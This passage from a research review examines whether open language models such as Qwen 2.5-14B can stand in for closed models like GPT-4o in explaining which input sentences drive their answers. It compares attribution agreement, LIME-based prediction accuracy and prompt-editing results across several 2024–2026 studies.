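These medians combine easy and hard cases, so they don't show when a user can trust the open model. Chlenski and colleagues found a sign of this that can be measured with the open model alone. For each prompt, they removed the most important sentence of the passage and measured how much Qwen 2.5-14B's support for its own answer fell. They then compared the third of prompts where support fell most with the rest.

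| | Top third | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and GPT-4o have the same most influential sentence | 82% | 47% |
| $r^2$ between their attributions for passage sentences | 0.57 | 0.14 |

On the top third, picking a sentence at random would match GPT-4o's 29% of the time. Picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time, so this simple rule achieves nearly two thirds of Qwen's improvement over chance without a language model. Qwen's attributions give more information than word overlap does about how much each sentence matters. After adjusting for differences between prompts, their sizes explained 61% of the variation in the sizes of GPT-4o's attributions, compared with 26% for the number of shared words.

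The pattern held for all six models behind APIs, with matches of 76% to 86% on the top third. It also held when Llama 3.1-8B was the surrogate. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not work as a substitute, because Qwen typically matched the closed models slightly less often on the third of prompts where it was most confident than on the rest (57% against 61%).

On Qwen's top third, a typical pair of closed models agreed 78% of the time. Qwen is therefore about as good a guide to GPT-4o as another closed model. But this also suggests that most competent models find the same sentence, so a match provides little information specific to GPT-4o.

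The method works mainly for answers that the passage states outright. Qwen answered "true" on more than four fifths of the top third. When it answered "false", the match with closed models was only 53% to 68%, probably because such answers often depend on what a passage leaves out, which removing a sentence can't reveal.

Like the circuits that reproduced few of GPT-2's mistakes, Qwen is a poor guide to another model's errors. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the same sentence was most influential for both in 40% to 49% of top-third prompts, no more often than in the other prompts. When Qwen made the same mistake, the rate was 66% to 80%. Someone investigating a closed model's error would therefore need an open model that makes the same error.

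### Predicting answers with a borrowed explanation

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different measure. They made LIME explanations of small open models and used them to predict GPT-4o's answers on altered inputs. On six data sets, explanations from Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were at least 90% as accurate as explanations made from GPT-4o. On sentences from film reviews, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model's explanations correctly predicted 89.6% of GPT-4o's answers, compared with 91.7% for explanations made from GPT-4o.

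The method uses an open model's explanation only if the open and closed models give the same answer to the unaltered input. This check matters most where the models often disagree. On chemistry questions, it raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model's explanations from 58.6% to 73.4%, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o's own explanations.

After the same check, however, a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy. Chlenski and colleagues had found that this model's attributions agreed unusually poorly with those of other models. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from easy cases, such as deletions that leave the answer unchanged, which an explanation can predict correctly even if it gives the wrong weight to every word.

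Liu and colleagues also used borrowed explanations to edit GPT-4o's prompts, then tested the edited prompts on GPT-4o. They added misleading examples until its accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example that an explanation marked as harmful. On film reviews, this raised accuracy to 94.0% with a small model's explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own. Deleting examples at random raised it only to 87.1%, so the borrowed explanations did help. For this purpose, they were almost as good as GPT-4o's own.

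A surrogate may be useful for finding relevant evidence even if it behaves differently from the original. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) compared models that traced AI agents' actions back to their sources. Models that were better at reproducing an agent's action were not consistently better at finding its sources. However, the study judged the sources against outside annotations, so a surrogate could score well by finding the annotated evidence even if the agent had relied on something else.

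### Longer texts and designed inputs

Chlenski and colleagues did not test free-form text, which is what most people use language models for. A paragraph has no single pair of words whose probabilities could summarise it. Their closest test was LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Prediction and attribution fidelity were both only about 0.11. Liu and colleagues included short written answers, but they scored each by its similarity to the original answer and did not compare the two models' attributions.

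*AttriBoT* (2024) offers a possible approach for longer texts. A small model calculates the probability of the large model's response, first with the full context and then with one part removed. The resulting attributions correlated highly with the large model's own. But the two models came from the same family, and checking the result requires the large model's probability for its entire response, which a list of the 19 most likely next words does not provide.

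Another open question is whether researchers can use an open model to predict how to change a closed model's stated reasons. Nobody seems to have optimised an input on an open model to change the reason a closed model gives for its answer, then checked whether the reason changed as predicted. If this worked, researchers would need to compare the result with results from other open models, since inputs that fool one model often fool others. They would also need to measure separately what influenced the answer, because the stated reason can change while the answer still depends on the same sentence in the input.
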